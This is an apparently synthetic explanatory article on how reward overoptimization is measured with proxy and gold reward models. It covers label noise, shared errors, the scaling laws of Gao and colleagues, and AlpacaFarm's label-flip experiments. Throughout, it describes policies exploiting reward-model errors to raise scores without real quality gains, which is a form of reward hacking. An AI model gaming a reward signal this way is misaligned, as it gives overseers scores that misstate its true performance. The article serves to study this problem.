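# Label Noise and Shared Training Between Proxy and Gold Reward Models in Overoptimization Experiments

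## How overoptimization is measured without human judges

Developers often train language models to earn high scores from a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The reward model is fitted to people's choices between responses, but the fit is never perfect, so a search for high-scoring responses finds some that the reward model overrates as well as some that are good. Past some point in training, the scores keep climbing while the quality they should track stalls or falls. This is called reward overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

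Measuring overoptimization requires a measure of quality separate from the reward model being optimized. Human judgments are expensive when a study needs many measurements of small differences, so many experiments instead treat the scores of one large reward model, called the gold reward model, as the truth. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy reward model is trained on those labels. Researchers then optimize a language model, known as the policy, against the proxy and track the gold score. This design is cheap and repeatable, but it differs from real training in two ways that could distort the result. The gold model's labels usually contain no noise, whereas people disagree with one another. The gold and proxy models were also often trained from the same pretrained model, so they may share mistakes that do not show up in the gold score.

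### From pairs of responses to a score

Reward models learn from comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They took a language model that could already write summaries, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained the result to predict the labelers' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as simple and widely used. It turns a difference in score into a probability:

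$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. The training loss for one labeled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual winner, $-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$. If the winner's score is 1 point above the loser's, the loss is 0.31. If it is 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards the right order. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and researchers set it by convention.

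Human labelers often disagree about which response is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, which gave up to 36 pairs per ranking. The trained labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and labelers erred independently, roughly one label in six would go against the majority view. This is only a rough estimate, because real pairs vary a lot in difficulty.

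### Two ways to optimize against the score

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The policy's parameters don't change, but the selected responses follow a new distribution, and a larger n means harder optimization. Researchers measure the shift from the old distribution in nats, using the KL divergence, which is the log-ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new distribution.

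For best-of-n there is a formula, and the derivation is short. Suppose that no two responses tie. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the starting policy's output that scores no higher. A single random response has a uniformly distributed u. The best of n has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the average log-ratio is $\log n + (n-1)\,E[\log u]$, and for the best of n the expectation of log u is −1/n. Hence

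$$KL = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL formula for best-of-n sampling does not include the reward model, so every proxy, good or bad, gives the same KL at the same n. This makes proxies easy to compare. Reaching a large KL takes a very large number of samples: n = 256 gives about 4.5 nats, n = 1,000 about 5.9, and n = 60,000 about 10.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL. Its counterexample to exact equality is a model with two equally likely outputs. The true KL for this model never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap comes from repeated samples, so the formula is close to exact when the same response rarely appears twice among the n draws, as with long free-form answers.

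The other route is reinforcement learning (RL). The policy generates a response, the proxy scores it, and an algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, so that the quantity to maximize is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

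where a larger β keeps the policy closer to home. Unlike best-of-n, RL builds each update on the last, and the policy can travel a long way.

To measure overoptimization with human judges, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, using a range of values for this penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. So quality also falls when humans are the judges, not only in the synthetic method. But this experiment produced one curve for one reward model, and measuring how the curve changes with the size of the reward model or the amount of data would take dozens of curves.

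### The synthetic setup of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The proxy–gold method for getting those dozens of curves comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human rankings. Their main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations.

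The researchers used human preferences only to train the gold model. To train the proxies, they had the policy write pairs of responses to the same prompt and marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they set aside 10,000 for validation. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and dropped two smaller ones that barely beat chance. They then optimized against each remaining proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

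Scores from different reward models need a common scale before they can be plotted together. Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. They also rescaled each proxy using a validation set of soft labels, which are probabilities, because the binary training labels had left the proxies miscalibrated.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple curves describe the gold score R:

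$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β come from fitting, separately for each method, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty above. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly it bends back down. The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d, with its peak at d = α/2β. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then declines more gently. (It cannot be right near zero, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.)

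With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to a KL of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Increasing n to 60,000 lowers the score only to 1.16. Because KL grows with the logarithm of n, best-of-n experiments show little of the decline after the peak.

Gao and colleagues tested one of these fits beyond the data used to choose it. They chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they ran the experiment to n = 60,000. The coefficients also change smoothly with proxy size. Larger proxies have a smaller β, and for RL, α hardly changes at all. Training a proxy on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size performed close to chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization, but its gold score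 peaked at nearly the same KL.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in score. It warns against using KL to compare the two methods. Their results are much closer when gold score is plotted against proxy score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and it uses GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The formula for the RL curve also fit these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. This is some evidence that the curve's shape does not depend on one particular gold model, but it does not show how high the curve would peak or how steeply it would fall with human judges.

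### Clean labels and a single model family

Two choices in this setup matter for everything built on it, and the 2022 paper spends very little space on either.

Gao and colleagues used a deterministic labeling rule, under which the response with the higher gold score always wins, however small the difference. The alternative is to sample each label at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability. If two responses' gold scores differ by 0.2, a sampled label reverses their order 45% of the time; if they differ by 3, it does so about 5% of the time. Deterministic labels always match the gold model's ranking, so they give the proxy cleaner information about close calls than any group of human labelers could. But they give it less information about the size of the difference, because small and large differences produce the same label. Gao and colleagues explain the choice only in a footnote, where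 they report that they tried sampling and got noisier results. Reducing noise makes sense for fitting smooth curves, but it is an odd reason when the goal is to imitate human labels, because the noise is part of what needs imitating.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses the deterministic rule as its noiseless case, citing Gao and colleagues, and adds sampled labels as a separate condition. Parts of the experiment are much larger than in the original, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Unlike the original, it takes the gold and proxy models from different families, using a Llama model as the gold and Qwen3 models as the proxies.

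The 2022 experiments had no such separation. The policies, proxies and gold model all started as pretrained models from the GPT-3 series. The proxy and gold models may therefore share errors, departing from human judgement in the same way. If both overrate a confident tone, for example, the policy drifts towards that tone, both scores rise, and the graph shows an improvement. The experiment can't detect this error, because the gold model is the only check on the proxy and shares it.

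Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic setting might not transfer to the real world, "for instance because there is substantial correlation between RMs" (reward models). They do not quantify the correlation or say which way it would shift the curves. The main limitation they name is broader, that the setting covers only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels and leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their example of the second mismatch is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

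A sample in the paper's appendix illustrates the problem. The prompt is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picks "A sponge", the usual answer, which has a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picks a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. This is the kind of overoptimization the method is meant to catch. But best-of-30,000 picks a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, the highest gold score of the three. Any human judge would have marked the change from sponge to pothole as a loss, but the gold model scores it as a small gain. One riddle can't establish an average, and Gao and colleagues note that single questions are much messier than the averaged curves.

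### Three readings of "amount of overoptimization"

Even if the gold model is perfect, researchers still have to choose what to report. They use "overoptimization" for at least three quantities, which can give completely different results.

- The fall from the peak is the highest gold score of the run minus the final gold score.
- The proxy–gold gap is the final proxy score minus the final gold score, with both set to zero at the start.
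- The capture index is 1 minus the gold gain divided by the proxy gain. It gives the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score does not match.

The newest of these measures is the capture index, which *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines as part of an analogy with economics, in which the gap is "rent" and the fall is "deadweight loss". A value of 0 means the gold score rose as much as the proxy score, 1 means the gold score did not rise at all, and anything above 1 means the gold score ended below where it began. Four invented runs show how the quantities differ.

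| Run | Final proxy gain | Peak gold gain | Final gold gain | Fall from peak | Gap | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In run A the gold score climbs and then stalls, so measuring only the fall would suggest no overoptimization, while the capture index shows that 60% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold score. Run B ends with the same scores, but stopping earlier would have given a better policy, and only the fall shows this. Run C is a shorter version of A, with a quarter of the gap and the same capture index. Run D is rarer but possible. Its gold score rises faster than the proxy score early on and then slips back, so the fall is above zero while the gap and the capture index are both zero.

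Run A is close to what Wang and colleagues observed. Their RL runs finished with capture indices between 0.41 and 0.66, while the gold score fell from its peak by at most 0.10 standard deviations. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, and the capture index rose from 0.07 near the start to 0.39 at the end. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can drift.

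*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains policies against written grading criteria and finds that the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, as with learned reward models. In its medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72% and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. By subtraction, the gold score lost only about 3 points, so most of the widening came from the proxy score rising without a matching gain in the gold score. In the science run, the gold score fell much further, by 22 points.

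Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty made overoptimization worse if it is measured by the gap between the two scores, but if it is measured by the gold score, the penalty's only effect was to stop the run sooner.

An advantage of the fall from the peak is that it needs only the gold score. The gap and the capture index also depend on the proxy's units, which are partly a matter of convention. If the proxy gains 2 and the gold score gains 1, the capture index is 0.5. If the proxy's scores were halved, the index would be 0, even though the policy's responses would be the same. This matters when labels are noisy, because a proxy trained on noisier labels tends to learn smaller score differences. Without careful rescaling, the gap can then shrink even though the policy is no better. Gao and colleagues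 rescale their proxies against soft labels. Wang and colleagues standardize every reward model on the outputs of their starting policies, and they compute the capture index only when the proxy has gained at least 0.25 standard deviations, because the ratio is unstable below that.

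## What theory predicts from random label errors and from shared errors

Random label errors average out over a large enough training set, but shared errors do not. If the gold model always overrates a confident tone, for example, every additional label repeats the mistake.

### Random flips keep the ranking but cost data

Let p be the probability that a clean label prefers response A to response B. Now suppose that errors reverse each label with probability ε, the flip rate, whatever the two responses are. The final label prefers A if a clean label for A survives or a clean label for B flips, so the new probability is

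$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Randomly flipping labels with probability ε multiplies every preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.25, a 90% preference becomes 70%, and a 60% preference becomes 55%. As long as ε is below one half, no preference crosses 50%, so a reward model can still learn the right order.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive the same formula in *ROPO* for direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They correctly conclude that DPO does not tolerate noise, because flipped labels change the probabilities it converges to. But the flips don't change the order of the responses, and best-of-n uses only that order.

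Recovering the order does take more labels. If n people compare the same close pair, the expected margin of votes for the better response is proportional to n(1 − 2ε), while the random scatter in that margin grows as √n. Keeping the same ratio of margin to scatter therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is about 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, four times at 0.25 and 25 times at 0.4. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) analyze a version of DPO that corrects for flips. Their upper bound on the policy's error is proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n), so holding it constant requires the same multiplier on n. They assume that the flip rate is known and the same for every pair.

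Label errors increase the number of labels needed by more when pairs are lopsided. The table applies the formula at ε = 0.25. Its last column gives the number of labels that an analyst who knows ε and corrects for it needs to estimate the score difference as precisely as with clean sampled labels.

| Clean score difference | Clean preference | Preference after flips | Fitted score difference | Labels needed, relative to clean |
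|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 52% | 0.10 | 4 times |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 | 5 times |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 0.98 | 18 times |
| 6 | 99.8% | 75% | 1.09 | about 300 times |

When one label in four is wrong and the loss has no correction for this, the fitted difference between two scores cannot exceed 1.10, however much better one response is. The training loss weights each label by how improbable it is under the model. When two scores already differ by 3 in the right direction, one wrong label therefore pulls on them about 20 times as hard as one right label. Three right labels balance one wrong label at a difference of log 3, or 1.10.

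A reward model can't match all of these shrunken differences. If A leads B by 3 points and B leads C by 3, the table gives fitted leads of 0.98 each, which add up to 1.96, but the labels comparing A with C imply a lead of 1.09. Training produces a compromise between these values, and if some kinds of pairs are much rarer than others, the compromise could in principle reverse a close ranking.

Shrinking every score by the same factor has no effect on best-of-n. In RL with a KL penalty, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the policy ends up closer to where it started. A run with noisy labels might therefore show less overoptimization only because the policy was optimized less.

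Uniform flips imitate sampled labels poorly, because the errors in sampled labels fall mostly on pairs with close gold scores. The Bradley–Terry loss assumes this pattern of errors, so with enough data the fitted score differences match the gold model's, with no upper limit on their size. Flipping deterministic labels at ε = 0.25 instead gives every pair a 75% preference for the response with the higher gold score, whether the scores differ by 0.2 or by 6. The flips add errors on obvious pairs and don't restore the information about the size of the difference that deterministic labels lack. At the same average error rate, sampled labels should do less damage, because they mostly reverse pairs whose responses are about equally good.

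### From annotator agreement to a flip rate

Human preference datasets usually come with an agreement rate, not a flip rate, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and two annotators each get it wrong independently with probability ε. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Writing A for the agreement rate and solving for ε gives

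$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}, \qquad \frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2} = \frac{1}{2A-1}$$

If annotators disagree on 25% of pairs, the flip rate is about 0.15, and training needs twice as much data as it would with clean labels. A flip rate of 0.25 would mean that annotators agree on only 62.5% of pairs, and training would need four times as much data. So an experimenter who flips a quarter of the labels to imitate 25% disagreement adds far too much noise. At InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement, training needs about 2.2 times as much data.

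Liang and colleagues cite studies that put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%. If 40% were a uniform flip rate, two annotators would agree only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. If it were instead the rate at which annotators disagree, the flip rate would be about 28%, which is high but plausible.

The conversion assumes that annotators err independently and that every pair has the same ε, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Suppose that annotators always get half of the pairs right and toss a coin on the other half. They still disagree on 25% of pairs, but their average error rate is 25%, not the 15% that the conversion gives. These errors are harmless if the coin-toss pairs are true ties. Annotators may also share habits. Two annotators who both favor long answers will agree when this makes them both wrong, so their agreement rate overstates their accuracy.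 More labels from the same people won't average this error out.

### Independent error opens a gap but does not cause a fall

A reward model trained on limited, noisy data gives scores with some error left in them. In the simplest model of this error, the proxy score is the gold score X plus an independent error Z, and both are Gaussian. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score of a response with proxy score c is then

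$$E[X \mid X+Z=c] = E[X] + \left(c - E[X] - E[Z]\right)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

This is regressional Goodhart, the same effect as regression to the mean. Responses with very high proxy scores tend to be good responses whose errors also happened to be positive. If Var(X) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.5, the gold score rises by two thirds of a point for each point of proxy gain. The capture index stays at one third throughout the run, and the gold score keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy.

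Independent error, whether or not it is Gaussian, also cannot push the average gold score below its starting level under best-of-n. Of two responses with the same error, the better one gets the higher proxy score, so picking high proxy scores either favors better responses or makes no difference. If a best-of-n run ends below its starting gold score by more than sampling noise, with a capture index above 1, the proxy's errors must depend on response quality.

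Flipped labels should increase Var(Z) when data are limited, which widens the gap between proxy and gold. Whether they also cause a fall in the gold score depends on which responses the extra error affects. A reward model's estimates are least certain for responses unlike those in its training data, because few labels constrain the scores there. Optimization moves the policy towards such responses, so flips could also contribute to a fall. How much they contribute has to be measured in the flip experiments.

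### What makes the gold score fall

Whether the gold score falls depends on whether the proxy's error favors the wrong responses, and whether it does so more as optimization goes on. The size of the error does not determine the outcome. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. However large the constant is, the proxy still ranks the responses perfectly.

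Correlation between error and quality is not enough to produce a peak. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the goal and the error as correlated Gaussian variables. With goal variance a, error variance b and covariance c, the goal eventually rises by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) per unit of proxy. This slope is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error. If the error varies more and the covariance is negative enough, the slope is negative and the goal declines from the first step. Because the scores are jointly Gaussian, the relationship is a straight line in either case, so the goal can't rise and then fall.

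Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their curves to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy's error grows as the policy leaves the region covered by the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so after the extra words stop helping. In their account, regressional error keeps α, the initial slope of the gold score, below the slope of the proxy score, and extremal error accounts for most of β, which bends the curve down. They also calculate what would happen if developers trained a new proxy on fresh labels at k points during an RL run. Under simplifying assumptions, this would only add β d log k to the final gold score, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The fresh labels would correct the extremal error but not the regressional error.

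*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) provides some evidence for this account. Its method trains a predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A response whose features are predicted poorly is probably unusual, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. With ordinary best-of-n, performance showed the usual rise and fall as n increased, but with the penalty it kept improving. Because penalizing unusual responses removed the fall, those responses were probably causing it.

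Another possible cause is heavy-tailed error, where the probability of larger errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the formal result closest to language model training. Suppose the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. As the required proxy score rises, the expected quality of the responses that reach it then returns to the starting average, because the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, which carry no information about quality. So the gold score can rise at first and then fall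 back to where it started. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

Heavy tails also make the KL penalty ineffective. If a policy's probability of producing responses with proxy scores above some large threshold t is raised to c/t, its average proxy score rises by about c. As t grows, the KL divergence from the original policy shrinks to zero, because under a heavy tail these responses were not very rare to begin with. A policy can therefore reach a very high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the original, with no gain in quality.

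Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence against heavy-tailed scores in these two models, but it doesn't directly address the tails of their errors.

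If the proxy's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold score should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably are not independent, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. In their example of dependent errors, quality is Gaussian with variance 1, and the proxy's error averages zero at every level of quality. The error has variance 4 for responses within one standard deviation of mean quality, and all other responses have no error.

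In this example, average quality rises to a peak of about 0.9 at a proxy score of 1.7, then falls to about 0.3 at a proxy score of 4, because most responses at that score are ordinary ones with large errors in their favor. Kwa and colleagues put the limit under further optimization at 0, but the calculation gives a slow recovery towards 1, since the better ordinary responses need smaller errors to reach a given score. A reward model with unbiased, light-tailed errors can therefore still produce overoptimization if it is less reliable on ordinary responses than on exceptional ones.

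In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, the errors are heavy-tailed and the worst responses tend to get the largest ones. The goal then falls to its minimum, which independent errors could never cause.

Theory leads us to expect a smooth curve with a single peak, whatever the cause. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a family of inference-time methods that includes best-of-n, the true reward changes direction at most once. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

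### What a reward model's accuracy can predict

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranks correctly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ask how well accuracy predicts overoptimization. They start from the regressional model with Gaussian gold scores and independent Gaussian error. More error lowers accuracy and raises the capture index, so each accuracy corresponds to one capture index. They compute the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple closed form. Two Gaussian score differences with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and the gold score gains ρ² per unit of proxy, so for an accuracy of a

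$$\text{capture index} = \sin^2(\pi a)$$

An accuracy of 75% predicts a capture index of 50%, an accuracy of 80% predicts 35%, and an accuracy of 90% predicts 10%.

Noise in the test labels can badly distort this prediction. Measured accuracy shrinks towards 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, as a preference probability. With a flip rate of 0.15, a proxy that ranks 80% of pairs correctly will match only 71% of the labels. The formula would then give a capture index of 62% instead of the correct 35%.

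To test the prediction, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B on one preference dataset, flipping a different fraction of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 proxy–gold pairs. They optimized against every proxy with best-of-n, up to n = 1,280, and with PPO, and measured the resulting gain in gold reward as a share of the gain from optimizing directly against the gold model. This share was generally higher for more accurate proxies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

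But proxies of similar accuracy could behave very differently, and some proxy-gold pairs fell far from the predicted curve. When the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell, even for proxies trained on flipped labels, but when the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the gold score fell clearly for nearly every proxy. Wen and colleagues attribute the departures from the curve to Goodhart effects other than the regressional one. Some departures may come from how the scores were scaled. Wen and colleagues normalized the scores before estimating the ratio of gold to proxy gain, and if that means they gave both scores unit variance, the theoretical model predicts a ratio of ρ, not ρ².

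Accuracy can miss a fall because it averages over typical pairs, while optimization selects the responses with the highest proxy scores. Suppose one response in a thousand is terrible but gets the highest proxy score. Only 0.2% of random test pairs include such a response, so accuracy barely changes. Best-of-10 picks one about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 picks one 63% of the time.

In another test, Wen and colleagues varied the base model or the amount of training data instead of the flip rate. Accuracy predicted the outcome less well when the reward models differed in amount of training data than when they differed in base model.

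### Errors that gold and proxy share

So far the gold score has been the truth. To see what happens when it isn't, let T be the true value of a response, as people would judge it after careful thought. The gold score G and the proxy score P are

$$G = T + C + U, \qquad P = T + C + V$$

Here C is the shared error, U is error found only in the gold score, and V is error found only in the proxy score. Suppose that all four parts are independent and Gaussian. The regression formula then gives the capture index that the experiment measures, using the gold score, and the one that it would measure if it could observe T:

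$$\text{measured} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(C)+\mathrm{Var}(V)}, \qquad \text{true} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)+\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(C)+\mathrm{Var}(V)}$$

Neither formula includes the gold model's private error U. This error adds scatter to the gold scores but averages out, because it has no influence on the optimizer.

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates from any experiment. They set Var(T) = 1 and Var(V) = 0.5.

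| Variance of shared error | Measured capture index | True capture index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |

As the shared error grows, the measured gold gain rises but the real improvement shrinks. In the second row, a proxy gain of 2 points brings 1.43 points of gold gain but only 1.14 points of real improvement. The same proxy and gold scores would arise with no shared error if responses differed more in true quality, with Var(T) = 1.25. Distinguishing these two cases requires a third measure, such as human judges.

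Shared error usually makes overoptimization look smaller than it is. It can even hide a fall in true quality completely, for instance if both reward models keep rewarding extra length after readers start to dislike it. But if both models understate real differences in quality, C is negatively related to T, and the measured index can come out too high.

The proxy and gold models share some errors because the proxy learns them from the gold model's labels. If the gold model scores a confident tone too highly, it will favor confident responses when it labels pairs, and any competent proxy will learn to do the same. Choosing a proxy from another model family does not remove this error, because the error is in the training data. Random label flips do not remove it either, because they preserve the gold model's preferences, including the mistaken ones.

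Common pretraining can add shared error that the labels do not contain. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same internal features, so they may generalize to unfamiliar responses in similar ways. This matters most far from the training data, where labels give little guidance and extremal error causes harm. If the proxy and gold models make the same errors there, the experiment will miss part of the fall in true quality.

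A third source is common preference data. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons pick up the same labelers' habits and accidental errors. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies only on the gold model's labels, so the proxies could inherit such errors only through those labels. Wen and colleagues' reward models shared a base model, a dataset and many of the flipped labels, because every label flipped for the 15% model was also flipped for the noisier models. A noisier proxy that reproduced those mistakes would have been scored as correct on them whenever the 15% model served as gold. Flips are therefore shared errors rather than random ones when the gold model learns from them as well as the proxy.

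A gold model from the proxy's own family may also be easier to imitate, which would shrink V. If Var(V) drops from 0.5 to 0.25 in the second row of the table, the measured capture index falls from 29% to 17% and the true index from 43% to 33%. This improvement is real within the experiment, but it would not carry over to a proxy trained on human labels, because people do not base their judgments on a language model's internal features.

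This objection applies even if one treats the gold model as an imaginary person whose judgment is correct by definition. Shared error then no longer counts as error, but the imaginary person is still unusually easy to imitate. Replacing the proxy with one from another family should therefore raise the measured capture index, because it both reduces C and increases V. If the gap widened after such a swap, one could not tell from that alone how much shared error the original experiment had hidden.

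## Experiments that flip preference labels

Random flips should widen the gap between proxy and gold scores, but theory doesn't establish whether they also make the gold score fall. Researchers have tested this by flipping some preference labels, training a reward model on the resulting data and optimizing against it. In the two main experiments, quality rose and then fell when 25% of the labels were flipped, and the fall was absent or hard to see without the flips. Both teams chose 25% at least partly because it made the fall visible, so it is unclear how much quality would fall at a realistic noise level.

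### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the first test of this kind in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that uses commercial language models instead of people to compare responses. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions. A simulated annotator picked the better response in each pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. They then optimized against the reward model and counted how often annotators preferred the results to responses from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. This win rate stands in for the gold score.

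The simplest annotator was GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. It agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). But it was far more consistent than people, so the team also built a noisier alternative from 13 annotators. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, mostly with different prompts. One GPT-4 prompt asked for long responses and another for short ones. The team also reversed 25% of the training labels by replacing a random half of them with coin tosses, which halved the cost of labeling.

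With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall with any optimization method tested. With the 13 annotators and the label flips, it rose and then fell, as it did in a parallel run with human labels. Dubois and colleagues conclude that an experimenter who relied on the single prompt would greatly overestimate how long developers can keep optimizing.

These two conditions differ in both the number of annotators and the flips, so Dubois and colleagues separate the two factors in an appendix, using best-of-n. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with n, whether one prompt or 13 annotators supplied the labels. Adding flips caused most of the fall in win rate. The fall was strongest with both 13 annotators and flips, and Dubois and colleagues say only that it "seems present" with flips alone.

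They also varied the flip rate and report that 25% was the lowest rate they tried that made the win rate fall. The text lists the rates as "0.17%, 25%, 35%", but the first figure must be an error. The graph's caption lists 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and a rate of 0.17% would have reversed only 17 labels out of 10,000. Reversing 17.5% of the labels, more than one in six, therefore produced no visible fall. A small fall could still have gone unnoticed, since win rates in the main results have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

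Choosing the noise rate this way made sense for a simulator meant to reproduce what happens with human labels. But if the researchers chose the rate because it produced a fall, the fall is not independent evidence that noise in human labels causes one.

### How the simulated noise compares with human noise

*AlpacaFarm* includes a separate measure of noise called variance, which is how often one annotation differs from the majority vote of three others. It was 0.10 for the single GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the 13 annotators, 0.43 for the 13 annotators with flips, and 0.35 for people. The human figure lies about halfway between those for the pool without flips and the pool with them, though Dubois and colleagues describe their simulated annotators as close to the human figure.

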